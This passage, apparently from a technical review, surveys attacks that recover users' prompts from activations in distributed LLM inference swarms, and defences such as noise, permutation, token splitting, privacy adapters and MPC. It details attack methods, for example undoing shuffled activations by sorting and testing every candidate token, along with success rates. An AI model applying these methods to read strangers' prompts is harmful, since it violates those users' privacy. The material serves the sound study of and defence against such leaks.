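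The new attack needs both the penalty and the check of candidate tokens against the activations. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a simpler attack on systems in which the client runs the early blocks. It searches for vectors and then takes the nearest token to each. When Qu and colleagues chose tokens this way, accuracy was 38.5% without the penalty and 54.9% with it. When they checked candidates against the activations but left out the penalty, accuracy was 65.1%.

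Nearly all the remaining errors occur because the search misses the correct token. That token was among the ten nearest tokens 69.4% of the time, among the language model's ten guesses 30.2% of the time, and in at least one of the two lists 89.5% of the time. When it was in either list, the attack picked it 99.2% of the time. Doubling the length of the lists made hardly any difference, but an attacker with enough time could avoid these misses by testing the entire vocabulary. The attack reached 88.4% accuracy with fairly little computation, and an attacker with all the weights can do better.

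### Names and common words

The attack fully recovered 66% of the names and other key terms in the airline reviews. This is lower than the 88.4% token accuracy partly because a name often has several tokens, and all of them must be right. If errors were independent, a three-token name would be fully recovered 0.884³ = 69% of the time. On the medical and legal texts, however, the attack fully recovered about 96% of key terms, which is higher than the token accuracy on those texts.

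In one published example, a passenger's review began with flight JP650 to Istanbul on 28 August. The recovered text gave the flight number as "pp250" and dropped a digit from the date, but Istanbul and the remaining hundred or so words were correct. The early mistakes didn't ruin the rest because the attack takes the best of about 20 candidates rather than requiring an exact match.

Słowikowski and Majewski looked more closely at which tokens attacks get wrong. Their attack also searches for a vector, but it works one position at a time and then tests the tokens nearest to that vector. They ran it on the last block of GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts from web pages. With 1,000 search steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. Increasing only the number of steps raised the rate to about 84%. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered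 97.5% of 200 prompts but took 27.5 seconds per token. In a direct comparison, SIPIT was far faster and more accurate, so an attacker would have little reason to prefer Słowikowski and Majewski's attack.

It does show which tokens a vector search tends to get wrong. In the less thorough setting, 417 of the 542 wrong tokens began a new word, and the most frequent errors were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The embeddings of very common tokens are close together, so a slightly inaccurate vector can be closer to the wrong token. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbours, and these tokens were almost always correct. Qu and colleagues had the same trouble with prepositions and punctuation, and added the language model's guesses to fix it. The two methods complement each other because a language model can easily guess "of" but not a patient's surname.

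A single accuracy figure can therefore hide whether an attack recovered the words that matter most to the user. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) measures recovery of medical terms, legal entities and identifiers separately from recovery of common words. *PANOPTICON* (2026) adapts the attack by Qu and colleagues to a dataset built around personal information, but only as a small demonstration of the dataset.

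### With a private adapter in the way

If the user has added a private LoRA adapter to the public model, the attacker knows only the part of it that their own server uses, so they can't reproduce the earlier servers' calculations exactly.

In the attack by Qu and colleagues, the attacker estimates the missing parts along with the text. The attacker first assumes that the adapter changes nothing and uses the base model to recover a rough version of the prompt. The attacker then keeps this text fixed and adjusts the assumed adapter until the text produces activations closer to the received ones. The attacker uses the improved adapter to recover a better version of the text, then repeats the two steps.

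On Guanaco-65B, a chatbot adapted from Llama-65B, this attack recovered 85.4% of the tokens and 59% of the names and key terms. Its token accuracy was only three percentage points lower than with all the weights. On two adapted models with 30 billion parameters, it recovered about 90% of the tokens. An adapter that only the client knows in full therefore barely protects the prompt.

Attacks recover prompts less accurately when the target model has changed more from the version the attacker knows. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked two descendants of Llama-3-8B: a version fine-tuned on medical instructions and Meta's successor, Llama 3.1. The attacker knew only the original Llama 3, but could send prompts to the target and train a copy to imitate its activations. The F1 score for an attack is high if the recovered text contains most of the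 prompt's tokens and few others, in any order. On questions about mental health, the best F1 scores were 43% for the medical model and 31% for Llama 3.1.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 85.4% for Guanaco, because the models, texts, measures and methods differ. Dong and colleagues take the token nearest to each vector, so even a small mismatch between the copy and the target can lead them to the wrong token. Qu and colleagues check several candidates against the activation. Nobody seems to have tried checking candidates this way on a heavily retrained model, and it might raise the lower figures considerably.

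### With nothing but queries

Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the earlier blocks but can send known text through them and record the activations it receives. The attacker uses these pairs to learn which activations belong to which tokens.

This works because an activation depends mostly on the latest token, though it also carries information about earlier ones. The researchers compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first block, the activations differed a lot at the fourth token, but only slightly at the four tokens that follow. Across many texts, activations for "the" form one cluster and those for "which" form another, so the attacker only has to work out which cluster each activation belongs to. The weak influence of earlier tokens may also be why the attack could still recover the airline review after making early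 errors.

The three attacks give the attacker progressively less to work with:

- **Unlimited queries and similar text.** The attacker has texts of the same kind as the victim's, such as Wikipedia articles, and trains a small neural network to name the token for each activation. About 200 examples of each token are enough.
- **Unlimited queries but different text.** A network trained on Wikipedia fails on tokens that it has never encountered. Near the end of GPT-2, its accuracy fell from 98% on Wikipedia to 61% on a set of questions, about a quarter of whose tokens were missing from the training text. The attacker fills the gap by placing each missing token after 256 random sequences and sending these through the model.
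- **Few queries and no text.** The attacker may send each token in the vocabulary only once, or up to 16 times. The attack names the tokens whose cluster is clear, uses these to train a network for harder cases, and lets a language model choose among the five nearest tokens for the rest.

Luo and colleagues ran these attacks on a local Petals setup with four small models, the largest being Phi-3.5 with 3.8 billion parameters. The first attack was more than 90% accurate at every depth they tested. They also report more than 90% for the second, but on prompts that contained made-up personal details, it recovered 92–98% of the tokens after the first block and 81–86% after the last.

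The third attack's reported accuracy is typically above 50%. On Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2, accuracy was 87–100% after the first block, 40–71% about halfway through, and 13–48% at the end. Accuracy near 50% can still reveal what the prompt says. From the middle of GPT-2, the attack recovered 53% of a question about the word "Slavs" in Yugoslavia's national anthem. It turned "Slavs" into "Slaves" and got several capital letters wrong, but the question was still easy to understand. From the last block, most of the recovered text was meaningless.

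The number of queries an attack needs is a weak obstacle in a volunteer swarm. For Phi-3.5, the second attack needed 73 million tokens and the third as few as 32,064. At the prices two commercial providers charged in late 2024, those tokens would cost $91–183 and 4–8 cents, respectively. Petals doesn't charge for queries, so an attacker there would mainly need time. Since a swarm's weights are public, the attacker could also produce the same training pairs on their own machines.

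Dong and colleagues tried another way to recover prompts when the model's weights are hidden from the attacker. They trained T5, a model often used for translation, to turn activations into text. Using activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, it exactly recovered 61% of short instructions that resembled its training data, but only 13% of somewhat longer prompts of a different kind. Its output could be fluent but missing whole sentences, which an attacker may find harder to notice than the stray foreign words that vector searches produce.

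Fluent results can also mislead researchers. When Luo and colleagues tested Vec2Text, an older method that rebuilds a text from its overall meaning, it turned a request about 7 November 1960 into one about 1 January 2020. Their own attack got the date right. Scores based on similarity of meaning overstate how useful such a wrong answer would be to an attacker looking for personal details.

### Does a later position in the chain protect the prompt?

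Researchers seem to disagree about whether prompts are harder to recover from later blocks. The table shows results for five attacks, with brackets giving the number of blocks the prompt had passed through. The measures differ between rows, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Attack | Model and measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing tokens one at a time (Thomas and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, prompts fully recovered | 100% (1) | 100% (16) | 99.7% (26) |
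| Vector search, then testing (Qu and colleagues) | Llama-65B, token accuracy | 93.2% (16) | 90.5% (40) | 87.5% (64) |
| Vector search only (Dong and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, F1 | 82.6% (8) | 69.1% (16) | 56.0% (32) |
| Many queries, different text (Luo and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B, token accuracy | 92.1% (1) | 89.5% (9) | 81.1% (16) |
| One query per token (Luo and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B, token accuracy | 87.5% (1) | 51.2% (9) | 12.7% (16) |

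Depth hardly affects the first attack because it only runs real tokens forwards through the model. The attack works as long as the correct token's activation differs measurably from those of the other candidates. These differences don't disappear in later blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between two prompts' activations was larger at the end of the model than at the beginning.

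In a vector search, the attacker works backwards through the blocks to calculate how a small change to a trial vector would affect the activation many blocks later, then uses the result to adjust the vector. Each block multiplies this effect, which can become too large to be useful. In the simplest search by Dong and colleagues, it reached the order of 10¹² after eight blocks of Llama-2-7B. This search recovered 53% of prompts exactly after two blocks but only 6% after eight, and its F1 score after 16 blocks was 7.6%.

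The researchers then limited the search by describing each trial vector as a mixture of fixed directions taken from the embedding table and keeping its values within bounds. This raised the score after 16 blocks to 69%. The score was higher after 24 blocks, at 75%, but fell to 56% at the end. The model computes the activations of block 24 from those of block 16, so they can't contain anything about the prompt that was missing eight blocks earlier. The lower score after block 16 must therefore come from the search, which the researchers noticed stopped improving sooner there. The score of the attack by Qu and colleagues declines more slowly because testing candidates corrects many of the search's mistakes.

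Query-based attacks weaken in later blocks because the clusters spread out and overlap, so the nearest cluster is more often the wrong one. A network trained on many examples can still separate the clusters, because activations have thousands of dimensions and clusters that overlap in some dimensions are distinct in others. An attack with only one example per token fails because a single example doesn't show the shape of a cluster.

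Prompts are harder to recover from later layers only when the attacker lacks the model's weights or uses a weaker method. In a public swarm, the owner of a server running late layers can use the method in the first row and recover almost as much of the prompt as the owner of a server running early layers.

### Long prompts, large models and live swarms

Most of these experiments used short prompts, but Dong and colleagues also attacked activations from the middle of Llama-3-8B using the 25 longest prompts from each of four medical and coding datasets. With the best settings, average F1 scores ranged from 92% to 98%, and the longest prompt, with 4,112 tokens, scored 87%. No prompt was recovered exactly. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, the attack recovered at least half of the long coding prompts exactly. The researchers suspect that a small difference in the attention step makes this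 model easier to attack, but they didn't test this.

Length alone doesn't protect a prompt, but these studies didn't test prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, such as a long report or a software project. Memory would become a problem at that length because the search adjusts vectors for the entire prompt at once, and the distance measure that worked best for Dong and colleagues needs memory that grows with the square of the length. Testing tokens in order avoids the memory problem but takes longer.

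The largest models in these tests had 65 to 70 billion parameters, and larger size didn't seem to protect the user. In one comparison with the same settings, Dong and colleagues scored 88% on a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% on an 8-billion-parameter one, though the margin of error was wide. Attacking the larger model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory. A larger limitation of the tests is that all the models were dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters of each block, whereas many of today's largest open models are mixtures of experts. Abrupt switches between experts might make it harder to match candidates, but an attacker could also use information about which experts are chosen.

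Batching might cause smaller differences. A busy server can process several users' tokens together, and the batch size can change how the GPU rounds its results. This wouldn't mix up the users' texts, because the server has to keep their activations separate to answer each client. But the attacker would have to allow for slightly larger mismatches, and none of these studies measured how many more errors that would cause.

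Nobody in these studies attacked strangers' prompts in a live swarm, which would have been unethical. Luo and colleagues came closest with their local Petals setup. In a public swarm, the activations would come from a mix of GPUs and pass through 8-bit compression. When Qu and colleagues simulated this, recovery was somewhat less accurate but still possible.

Before publishing, Qu and colleagues told the developers of Petals and LocalAI about the attack and gave them 60 days to respond. LocalAI, an open-source program for running models at home, can also split them across machines. The researchers report no reply from either project. They suggest working only with trusted participants and warning users not to enter sensitive information. An ordinary software patch couldn't fix the problem, because the attack uses only the activations that each server needs to do its work.

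## Can noise, permutation or a different split hide the prompt?

The client could alter the activations before sending them, or send each server fewer of them. These defences require much less computation than full cryptography, because the servers do almost the same calculations as they would without any defence.

A fair test of these defences assumes that the attacker knows which one the client uses. Anyone can download a volunteer swarm's software and study it, so only values that the client picks at random and keeps to itself can stay secret. Cryptographers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle, and *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* applies it to its own method. Some other defences looked strong at first but proved weaker when somebody tested them this way.

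### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each number in an activation, usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The client adds the noise before sending the activation to the first server it doesn't trust, so that server and all later ones work with the distorted values. Attackers can't subtract noise they don't know, but they often don't need to, because they only have to find which of a limited number of tokens best fits the distorted values.

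Suppose the activations of two candidate tokens differ by 0.1 in each of 8,192 numbers, the length of an activation in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Noise with σ = 1 is ten times as large as each difference, so an attacker can't tell from any single number which candidate is right. But over the whole vector, the distance between the two activations is 0.1 × √8192, or about 9. An attacker who picks the nearer candidate is wrong only if the noise shifts the activation more than half that distance towards the other one. The shift in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1, so this happens about three times in a million.

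When Qu and colleagues added noise with σ = 1, their attack still recovered 79.5% of the tokens, compared with 88.4% in their main test without noise. They concluded that the classical defences either badly damage the generated text or take too long.

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* measures this damage as perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The client ran the first four blocks of LLaMA-2-7B and added noise at each one, and the attacker trained a new classifier on the noisy activations. Each cell gives the attacker's token accuracy, with the model's perplexity in brackets.

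| Noise | Airline reviews | Medical notes | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% (32.9) | 85.1% (17.3) | 94.7% (10.0) |
| Bell curve, 0.1 | 76.4% (46.0) | 68.7% (21.4) | 89.4% (12.3) |
| Laplace, 0.1 | 64.9% (75.2) | 61.1% (31.5) | 85.8% (17.4) |
| Bell curve, 0.5 | 17.2% (2,537) | 26.7% (4,222) | 56.2% (903) |
| Laplace, 0.5 | 10.9% (7,580) | 19.9% (16,316) | 43.9% (2,636) |

Laplace noise has more extreme values than Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. With either kind, the weaker noise left most tokens readable. The stronger noise made the model useless, yet the attacker still recovered about half the tokens of the court cases. The σ values in the two studies aren't comparable, because activations differ in size between models and the second client added noise four times.

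Some schemes calibrate the noise to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one input can change what an observer is likely to receive. According to *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, these schemes face the same steep trade-off. Noise also protects less if the client sends the same conversation several times with fresh noise, since an attacker can halve the noise by averaging four copies.

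### Rounding and compression

Quantization rounds each number to one of 256 levels at 8 bits, or 16 at 4 bits. Because the rounding involves no secret, an attacker can round every candidate's activation in the same way before comparing it with the received one. This kind of matching fails only if two candidates become indistinguishable. Even at 4 bits, an activation can hold far more than the 15 bits that identify one of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, and von Strauss found only a modest number of collisions. Much coarser rounding would cause more collisions, but it would also remove distinctions that the model needs.

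A client can also use principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which activations vary most. Reducing LLaMA-2-7B's activations from 4,096 numbers to 256 in this way hardly hindered the attacker, who still recovered 87.2% of the tokens in the airline reviews, 82.6% in the medical notes and 94.6% in the court cases.

### Is there a free lunch?

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* proves a limit on all defences of this kind. If *x* is the prompt, *A* the protected activation and *y* the next token, then

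I(*A*; *y*) ≤ I(*A*; *x*)

where I measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. The client computes *A* from the prompt alone, so whatever *A* reveals about the next token must come from the prompt. An activation that revealed nothing about the prompt would be useless for predicting the reply. In this sense, there is no free lunch.

The inequality doesn't prove that a useful activation must reveal names and account numbers. The next token contains at most 15 bits, while a 1,000-token prompt can contain thousands, so the inequality would permit an activation that predicts the next token well and hides almost everything else. Whether such activations exist for real models is a question for experiments.

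The limit also applies only to what *A* reveals on its own. A client with a secret key can avoid it, because encrypted data may reveal nothing to the server and still produce a result that the client can decrypt.

Noise would do no harm if the client could remove its effect afterwards, and matrix multiplication allows this. If a server multiplies *E* + *M* by the weights *W*, subtracting *MW* from the result leaves *EW*. The same subtraction doesn't work for the steps between the multiplications, such as normalization, so Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, run those steps in trusted hardware. They report that token recovery fell from over 97.5% to 1.34%. But in their published formula, every mask is a mixture of vectors that the server also has, and there are fewer of these vectors than the activation has dimensions. That seems to leave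 the remaining directions unmasked for an attacker who knows the scheme.

### Computing on shuffled numbers

Permutation shuffles the numbers in an activation into a secret order without changing their values. A model can still compute with them if its weights are in a matching order. In this example, a layer multiplies an activation of three numbers by a matrix with three rows.

| | Activation | Rows of the matrix | Result |
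|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 3) | (12, 8) |
| Shuffled | (1, 2, 5) | (0, 3), (1, 0), (2, 1) | (12, 8) |

The first result is 2×1 + 5×2 + 1×0 = 12. The shuffled version moves the last number and the last row to the front, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. Swapping the matrix's two columns as well would give (8, 12), and the next matrix would then need its rows swapped.

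The other steps also work on shuffled numbers, because some functions treat each number separately and normalization depends only on the vector's mean and spread, which don't change with the order. A scheme can also shuffle the tokens, as long as it tracks which ones may attend to which others.

Thomas and colleagues examined three schemes that use this property:

- *PermLLM* does most of the work with MPC, but lets one party compute the non-linear steps directly on shuffled values, because these steps are slow under encryption.
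- In STIP, a model's developer gives the server shuffled weights and tells only the users the secret order. Users shuffle their embedded prompts before sending them.
- Centaur resembles STIP but adds secret sharing, an MPC technique, to the attention step, where the shuffles of queries and keys would otherwise cancel out.

The designers of all three argued that nobody could try every possible order. An activation with 4,096 numbers can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a figure with about 13,000 digits. *PermLLM* (2024) shuffles both the numbers and the tokens at some steps, which gives *N*! × (*d*!)^*N* possibilities for *N* tokens with *d* numbers each. It reports three seconds per token for ChatGLM-6B and names its non-standard assumption about random permutations as its main limitation.

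### Undoing the shuffle by sorting

The attacker can identify a token by comparing sorted values, without searching for the secret order among possibilities whose number has 13,000 digits. Suppose a server receives the shuffled activation (0.4, −0.2, 0.7). The attacker runs candidate tokens through the public blocks and gets (0.7, 0.4, −0.2) for "cats" and (0.1, 0.6, −0.3) for "dogs". Sorted from lowest to highest, the received activation and the one for "cats" both become (−0.2, 0.4, 0.7), while the one for "dogs" becomes (−0.3, 0.1, 0.6), so the token is "cats".

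Shuffling the tokens' activations doesn't help much either, because each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Exactly one activation therefore depends on the first token alone. The attacker runs the model on each possible token by itself, compares the result with all the shuffled activations, and sets the match aside. The attacker then tries each possible second token after the first and searches the remaining activations. This takes more comparisons than attacking unshuffled activations, but no more model runs per candidate.

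Thomas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts at six layers of each of two models. With both numbers and tokens shuffled, they perfectly decoded 99.0–99.9% of the prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 97.6–98.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Small rounding differences between computers can change the sorted order, but a wrong candidate rarely matched better than the right one as a result.

STIP and Centaur hide the embedding table from the server, which makes candidates harder to test. But in many models the embedding table is the transpose of the output layer's matrix, and the server has a shuffled copy of that matrix. In other models, the server's owner can collect embedded tokens from users' requests over time. In an open swarm, the table is public anyway.

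STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two quantities depend on each other. The theorem implies that, on average, a vector is less closely related to a randomly transformed and shuffled version of itself than to a single weighted sum of its numbers. Both papers conclude that attackers couldn't reconstruct the input. But Thomas and colleagues point out that even one weighted sum can be enough to tell candidate inputs apart. In that case, an attacker who had the sum for every candidate could look up the input.

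### Disguising the weights as well

Shuffling is a special case of multiplying an activation *x* by a secret invertible matrix *P*. The client can send *xP* while the server uses *P*⁻¹*W* instead of the weights *W*. The result is the same, because (*xP*)(*P*⁻¹*W*) = *xW*. Unlike a shuffle, a general *P* mixes the numbers in *x*, so sorting no longer reveals a match.

Covariant obfuscation, the subject of *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), changes data and parameters together in this way. The paper cites the attack by Thomas and colleagues and research on cracking substitution ciphers, which replace each letter with another. That research is relevant to any scheme that always disguises a token the same way, because common tokens remain common and an attacker can look for familiar patterns.

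Public weights are a further problem for all of these schemes. In the simple version above, a server's owner has both *W* from the public model and *P*⁻¹*W* from the client, and can normally solve for *P*. If the client has only shuffled the rows and columns of *W*, the owner can find each row's match in the public model by sorting the values in each row. A convincing test for use in a swarm would therefore give the attacker both sets of weights and many prompts with known disguises. More complicated disguises might withstand such an attacker, but the scheme's security would then depend on that complexity.

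Each client would also need its own disguised copy of the model, since clients who shared a secret could decode each other's prompts. For BLOOM at 8 bits per parameter, that means uploading 176 GB, which takes almost four hours at 100 Mbit/s. The servers would have to use different weights for each client, which removes much of the advantage of sharing the servers.

### Giving each server only some of the tokens

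After breaking the permutation schemes, the same group proposed a defence of their own. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade*, divide the prompt by token and leave the values unchanged. Most steps in a block handle each position separately, and only attention combines them. Cascade therefore uses two kinds of machine:

1. Each computing node holds some of the positions and calculates their queries, keys and values.
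2. Each attention node receives the queries of one group of positions and the keys and values of another. It computes this part of the attention step and returns the result, with the totals needed to weight it correctly.
3. The computing nodes combine these partial results, run the rest of the block on their own positions and continue with the next block.

Dividing the tokens among nodes does not change the final result. With ten tokens, three computing nodes and clusters of two, the first node gets tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second gets 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third gets 5 and 6.

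The first node's owner can read that node's four tokens from their embeddings. To find the others, the owner could use the later activation at position 7, which also depends on tokens 3 to 6, but would have to guess all the missing tokens together. Thomas and colleagues treat this as a gap of five positions, which with Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 means up to 256,000⁵, or about 10²⁷, runs of the model. Because the owner already knows token 7, only four tokens are missing, but that still means up to 256,000⁴, or about 4 × 10²¹, runs.

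These figures assume that the attacker searches without using context. If the context leaves about 20 plausible choices for each missing token, a gap of four tokens has only 160,000 likely combinations, which an attacker could easily test. Gaps therefore have to be much longer than the worst-case calculation suggests. With eight nodes and clusters of eight tokens, 56 tokens are missing between clusters, and even 20 choices for each would give about 10⁷³ combinations.

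The researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B to fill in the missing text from a node's activations after the first block. In a blog post with the same title, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues report the results as ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the original text appears in the right order, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Tokens per cluster | 4 computing nodes | 8 nodes | 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
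| 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

When a server holds single tokens scattered through the prompt, its owner can easily fill in the gaps. Larger clusters leave longer gaps but let the owner read longer pieces of the prompt directly. Eight tokens in a row can contain a full name or a phone number, and an average score doesn't show how sensitive such a fragment is. The reply leaks in a similar way, because the computing node that holds the latest token picks the next one.

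Cascade depends on the node owners not colluding. If all the computing nodes pooled their embeddings, they could read the whole prompt without running the model. If someone owns 5% of a large swarm and the client picks eight computing nodes at random, that person controls at least one of them in about a third of requests and two or more in about 6%.

Attention nodes add to this risk because each can receive information about two groups of positions. Cascade can divide the groups further to limit this, but the number of attention nodes grows with the square of the number of groups. Splitting eight groups into four parts each gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 attention roles. One machine can take on several roles, but its owner may then learn about more positions.

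Thomas and colleagues don't claim provable security for Cascade, but it was much faster than the two MPC systems it was compared with. With eight computing nodes, Cascade processed a 128-token prompt on BERT-Large, a small older model, in 1.58 seconds, while the MPC systems took 74 and 141 seconds and ordinary inference took 0.27. Cascade sent 0.2 GB of data, compared with 27 and 33 GB for the MPC systems. With two computing nodes, it took about 23 seconds to process a prompt of the same length on Llama-2-13B.

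These figures are less encouraging for volunteers. Each block needs one exchange to send data to the attention nodes and another to return it, so BLOOM's 70 blocks would need 140 exchanges per token, the same number that makes tensor parallelism impractical over the internet. In the published design, each computing node also runs its tokens through every block, so it needs the whole model's weights. Reducing that memory use would require dividing each node's blocks among more machines, all of which would receive activations for the same tokens.

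### Keeping the first blocks at home

The user's computer can also run the first and last blocks itself, as in SwarmLLM's optional mode. In February 2026, *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* reported measurements of such a system. A gaming graphics card ran the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 blocks, plus the embedding table and output layer. A rented A100 ran the other 28 blocks, with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds.

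Each token took 120 milliseconds, including 77 for the network. To save round trips, the system can guess several upcoming tokens from phrases that appeared in earlier calculations and check them together. At the best setting, this raised the average speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second. It helped most with code, which is repetitive, and hardly at all with creative writing. The same gaming card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens per second, so splitting makes sense only for models that don't fit on the card. A 12-billion-parameter model ran at nearly the same speed as the smaller one and needed 4.9 GB of local memory.

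The author trained a small neural network to identify tokens from the activations that reached the A100. It recovered fewer tokens when the user's computer ran more blocks. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* reports a similar test on LLaMA-2-7B, with medical notes and a larger classifier, in which running more blocks on the user's side helped much less.

| First blocks on the user's computer | Mistral 7B, small classifier | LLaMA-2-7B, larger classifier |
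|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | not tested |
| 4 | 44.3% | 84.7% |
| 6 | 44.8% | not tested |
| 8 | 34.8% | 80.7% |
| 12 | not tested | 80.2% |
| 16 | not tested | 81.1% |

The two classifiers were tested on different models and texts, but the small one also had only about 880 training examples. Its results varied by up to ten percentage points between runs, and its author calls them a lower bound on the risk. The decline in the first column probably reflects the weakness of the attacker, since the larger classifier did just as well after 16 blocks as after eight.

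Both attackers learned from examples and didn't need the weights of the user's blocks. With an ordinary open model, a server's owner has those weights too and can test tokens one at a time, which works almost perfectly at any depth. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* therefore assumes that the user has changed the local blocks in a way the server's owner doesn't know, for instance by fine-tuning them. The author didn't test whether this works, and Qu and colleagues' 85% recovery from a privately adapted model suggests that small changes aren't enough. The author also proposes changing the split point at random for each session, but an attacker could try every possible depth.

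### Training a model to hide the prompt

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, from June 2026, also keeps the first four blocks on the user's device, but adds a small trained module after each. These "privacy adapters" compress an activation's 4,096 numbers into as few as 256 and then expand them again. During training, a classifier tries to identify the tokens from the protected activations, and the adapters learn to make it fail while still letting the unchanged model predict the next token. A setting called λ controls how much weight privacy gets.

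On LLaMA-2-7B, the adapters increased total response time by less than 9%. The table gives token accuracy for three attacks at the narrowest width of 256, and the model's perplexity.

| | Airline reviews | Medical notes | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with knowledge of the adapters, λ = 0.5 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Newly trained classifier, λ = 0.5 | 63.4% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Vector search, λ = 0.5 | 47.4% | 47.5% | 46.0% |
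| Perplexity, λ = 0.5 | 90.1 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Classifier with knowledge of the adapters, λ = 0.9 | 36.1% | 12.5% | 32.0% |
| Newly trained classifier, λ = 0.9 | 38.9% | 34.8% | 34.5% |
| Perplexity, λ = 0.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 | 30.9 |

This is a much better trade-off than noise offers, especially for the court cases. The headline figure is "up to 35%" lower attack success, but in the detailed results, 35 percentage points is the largest gap between the recovery rates for common and "sensitive" tokens at λ = 0.9. "Sensitive" here means everything except the 118 most frequent function words and punctuation marks, so it includes the word "good" as well as a patient's diagnosis. At that setting, attackers still recovered 54–58% of the sensitive tokens.

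The researchers did give attackers full knowledge of the adapters, which few others have done. They describe all three attackers as newly trained, but in their results they label the first classifier as the one the adapters had trained against. The difference matters because a defence can learn to fool one particular attacker. At λ = 0.9, the first classifier recovered only 12.5% of the medical tokens, while a new one recovered 34.8%. The gap was even larger for adapters that add a correction to the activation instead of replacing it. These held the attacker they had trained against to about 50%, but a new attacker recovered over 85%.

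They explain this with a theorem that no information is lost if adding the correction never turns two different activations into the same one. They argue that a narrow bottleneck does lose information because it has room for less. But 256 numbers can hold 256 bits at just one bit each, and a token needs only 15. The theoretical upper limit on the attacker's success at this width is therefore above 100%, so it guarantees no protection. Principal component analysis also kept 256 numbers and protected almost nothing, so the benefit must come mainly from the training.

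None of the three attacks tests the whole vocabulary one token at a time. An attacker who knows the adapters could run every candidate token through the public blocks and the adapters, then compare each result with the protected activation. To stop this, the adapters would have to make the activations of different tokens identical, or so similar that rounding hides the difference, which is a stricter requirement than fooling a classifier.

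If these methods hid a drug's name from an attacker, the model couldn't use the name either. In one published example, the attacker's reconstruction of an airline review changed the route "RUN-SEY" to "LAX-G and" but kept most of the praise for the food and staff. That may be enough for a program that judges whether a review is positive. But to answer a question about a particular drug, the model has to identify the drug. Average perplexity can't show whether it still can, because it gives "the" as much weight as the drug's name.

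## What do encryption and trusted hardware guarantee, and at what cost?

In their first paper on Petals, Borzunov and colleagues named secure multi-party computation (MPC) and privacy-preserving hardware as possible future remedies for the privacy problem. Researchers have since run language models under homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on data it can't read. All three offer much more precise guarantees than noise or shuffling, but those guarantees depend on assumptions, some of which are hard to meet when the servers belong to strangers.

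### Splitting a number between two servers

In MPC, the client splits every number into random shares and gives one to each server. The servers compute with remainders after division by a fixed number, in practice a large power of two but 100 in this example. To hide the number 37, the client gives server A a random number, say 82, and gives server B 55. The shares add up to 137, which leaves a remainder of 37. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so a server learns nothing about the hidden number from its own share, however much computing power it has.

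Suppose a linear layer multiplies one activation value by 2 and another by 3, then adds the results.

| | First value | Second value | 2 × first + 3 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real values | 37 | 5 | 89 |
| Server A's shares | 82 | 61 | 347, remainder 47 |
| Server B's shares | 55 | 44 | 242, remainder 42 |

The two results add up to 89, the right answer, and the servers didn't have to exchange anything. This works for every multiplication of an activation by public weights.

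This method fails when a step isn't linear, such as squaring. The square of 37 is 1,369, which leaves 69 when only the last two digits are kept. Server A squares its share, 82, and gets 24, and server B squares its share, 55, and gets 25, but these add up to only 49. The missing 20 comes from 2 × 82 × 55, which neither server can calculate from its own share alone.

The usual solution needs random numbers *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab*, which someone has to prepare and split into shares beforehand. To multiply two hidden values *x* and *y*, the servers reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* to each other. These differences give nothing away, because *a* and *b* are random and the servers use them only once. The product is then

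*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

and each server can compute a share of it by itself. The servers can handle many multiplications in one exchange, but a step that depends on the result of another has to wait for it.

A transformer block has many such steps. Attention multiplies hidden queries by hidden keys, then applies softmax, which uses exponentials and a division to turn the resulting scores into weights. Normalization needs a square root, and the feed-forward network applies a function such as GELU to each number. MPC systems usually replace these functions with polynomials, often a different one for each range of inputs, and the servers must select the right polynomial without learning which range the input is in. Neither of the shares 82 and 55 alone reveals that the hidden number is below 50, so even a simple comparison needs a special protocol.

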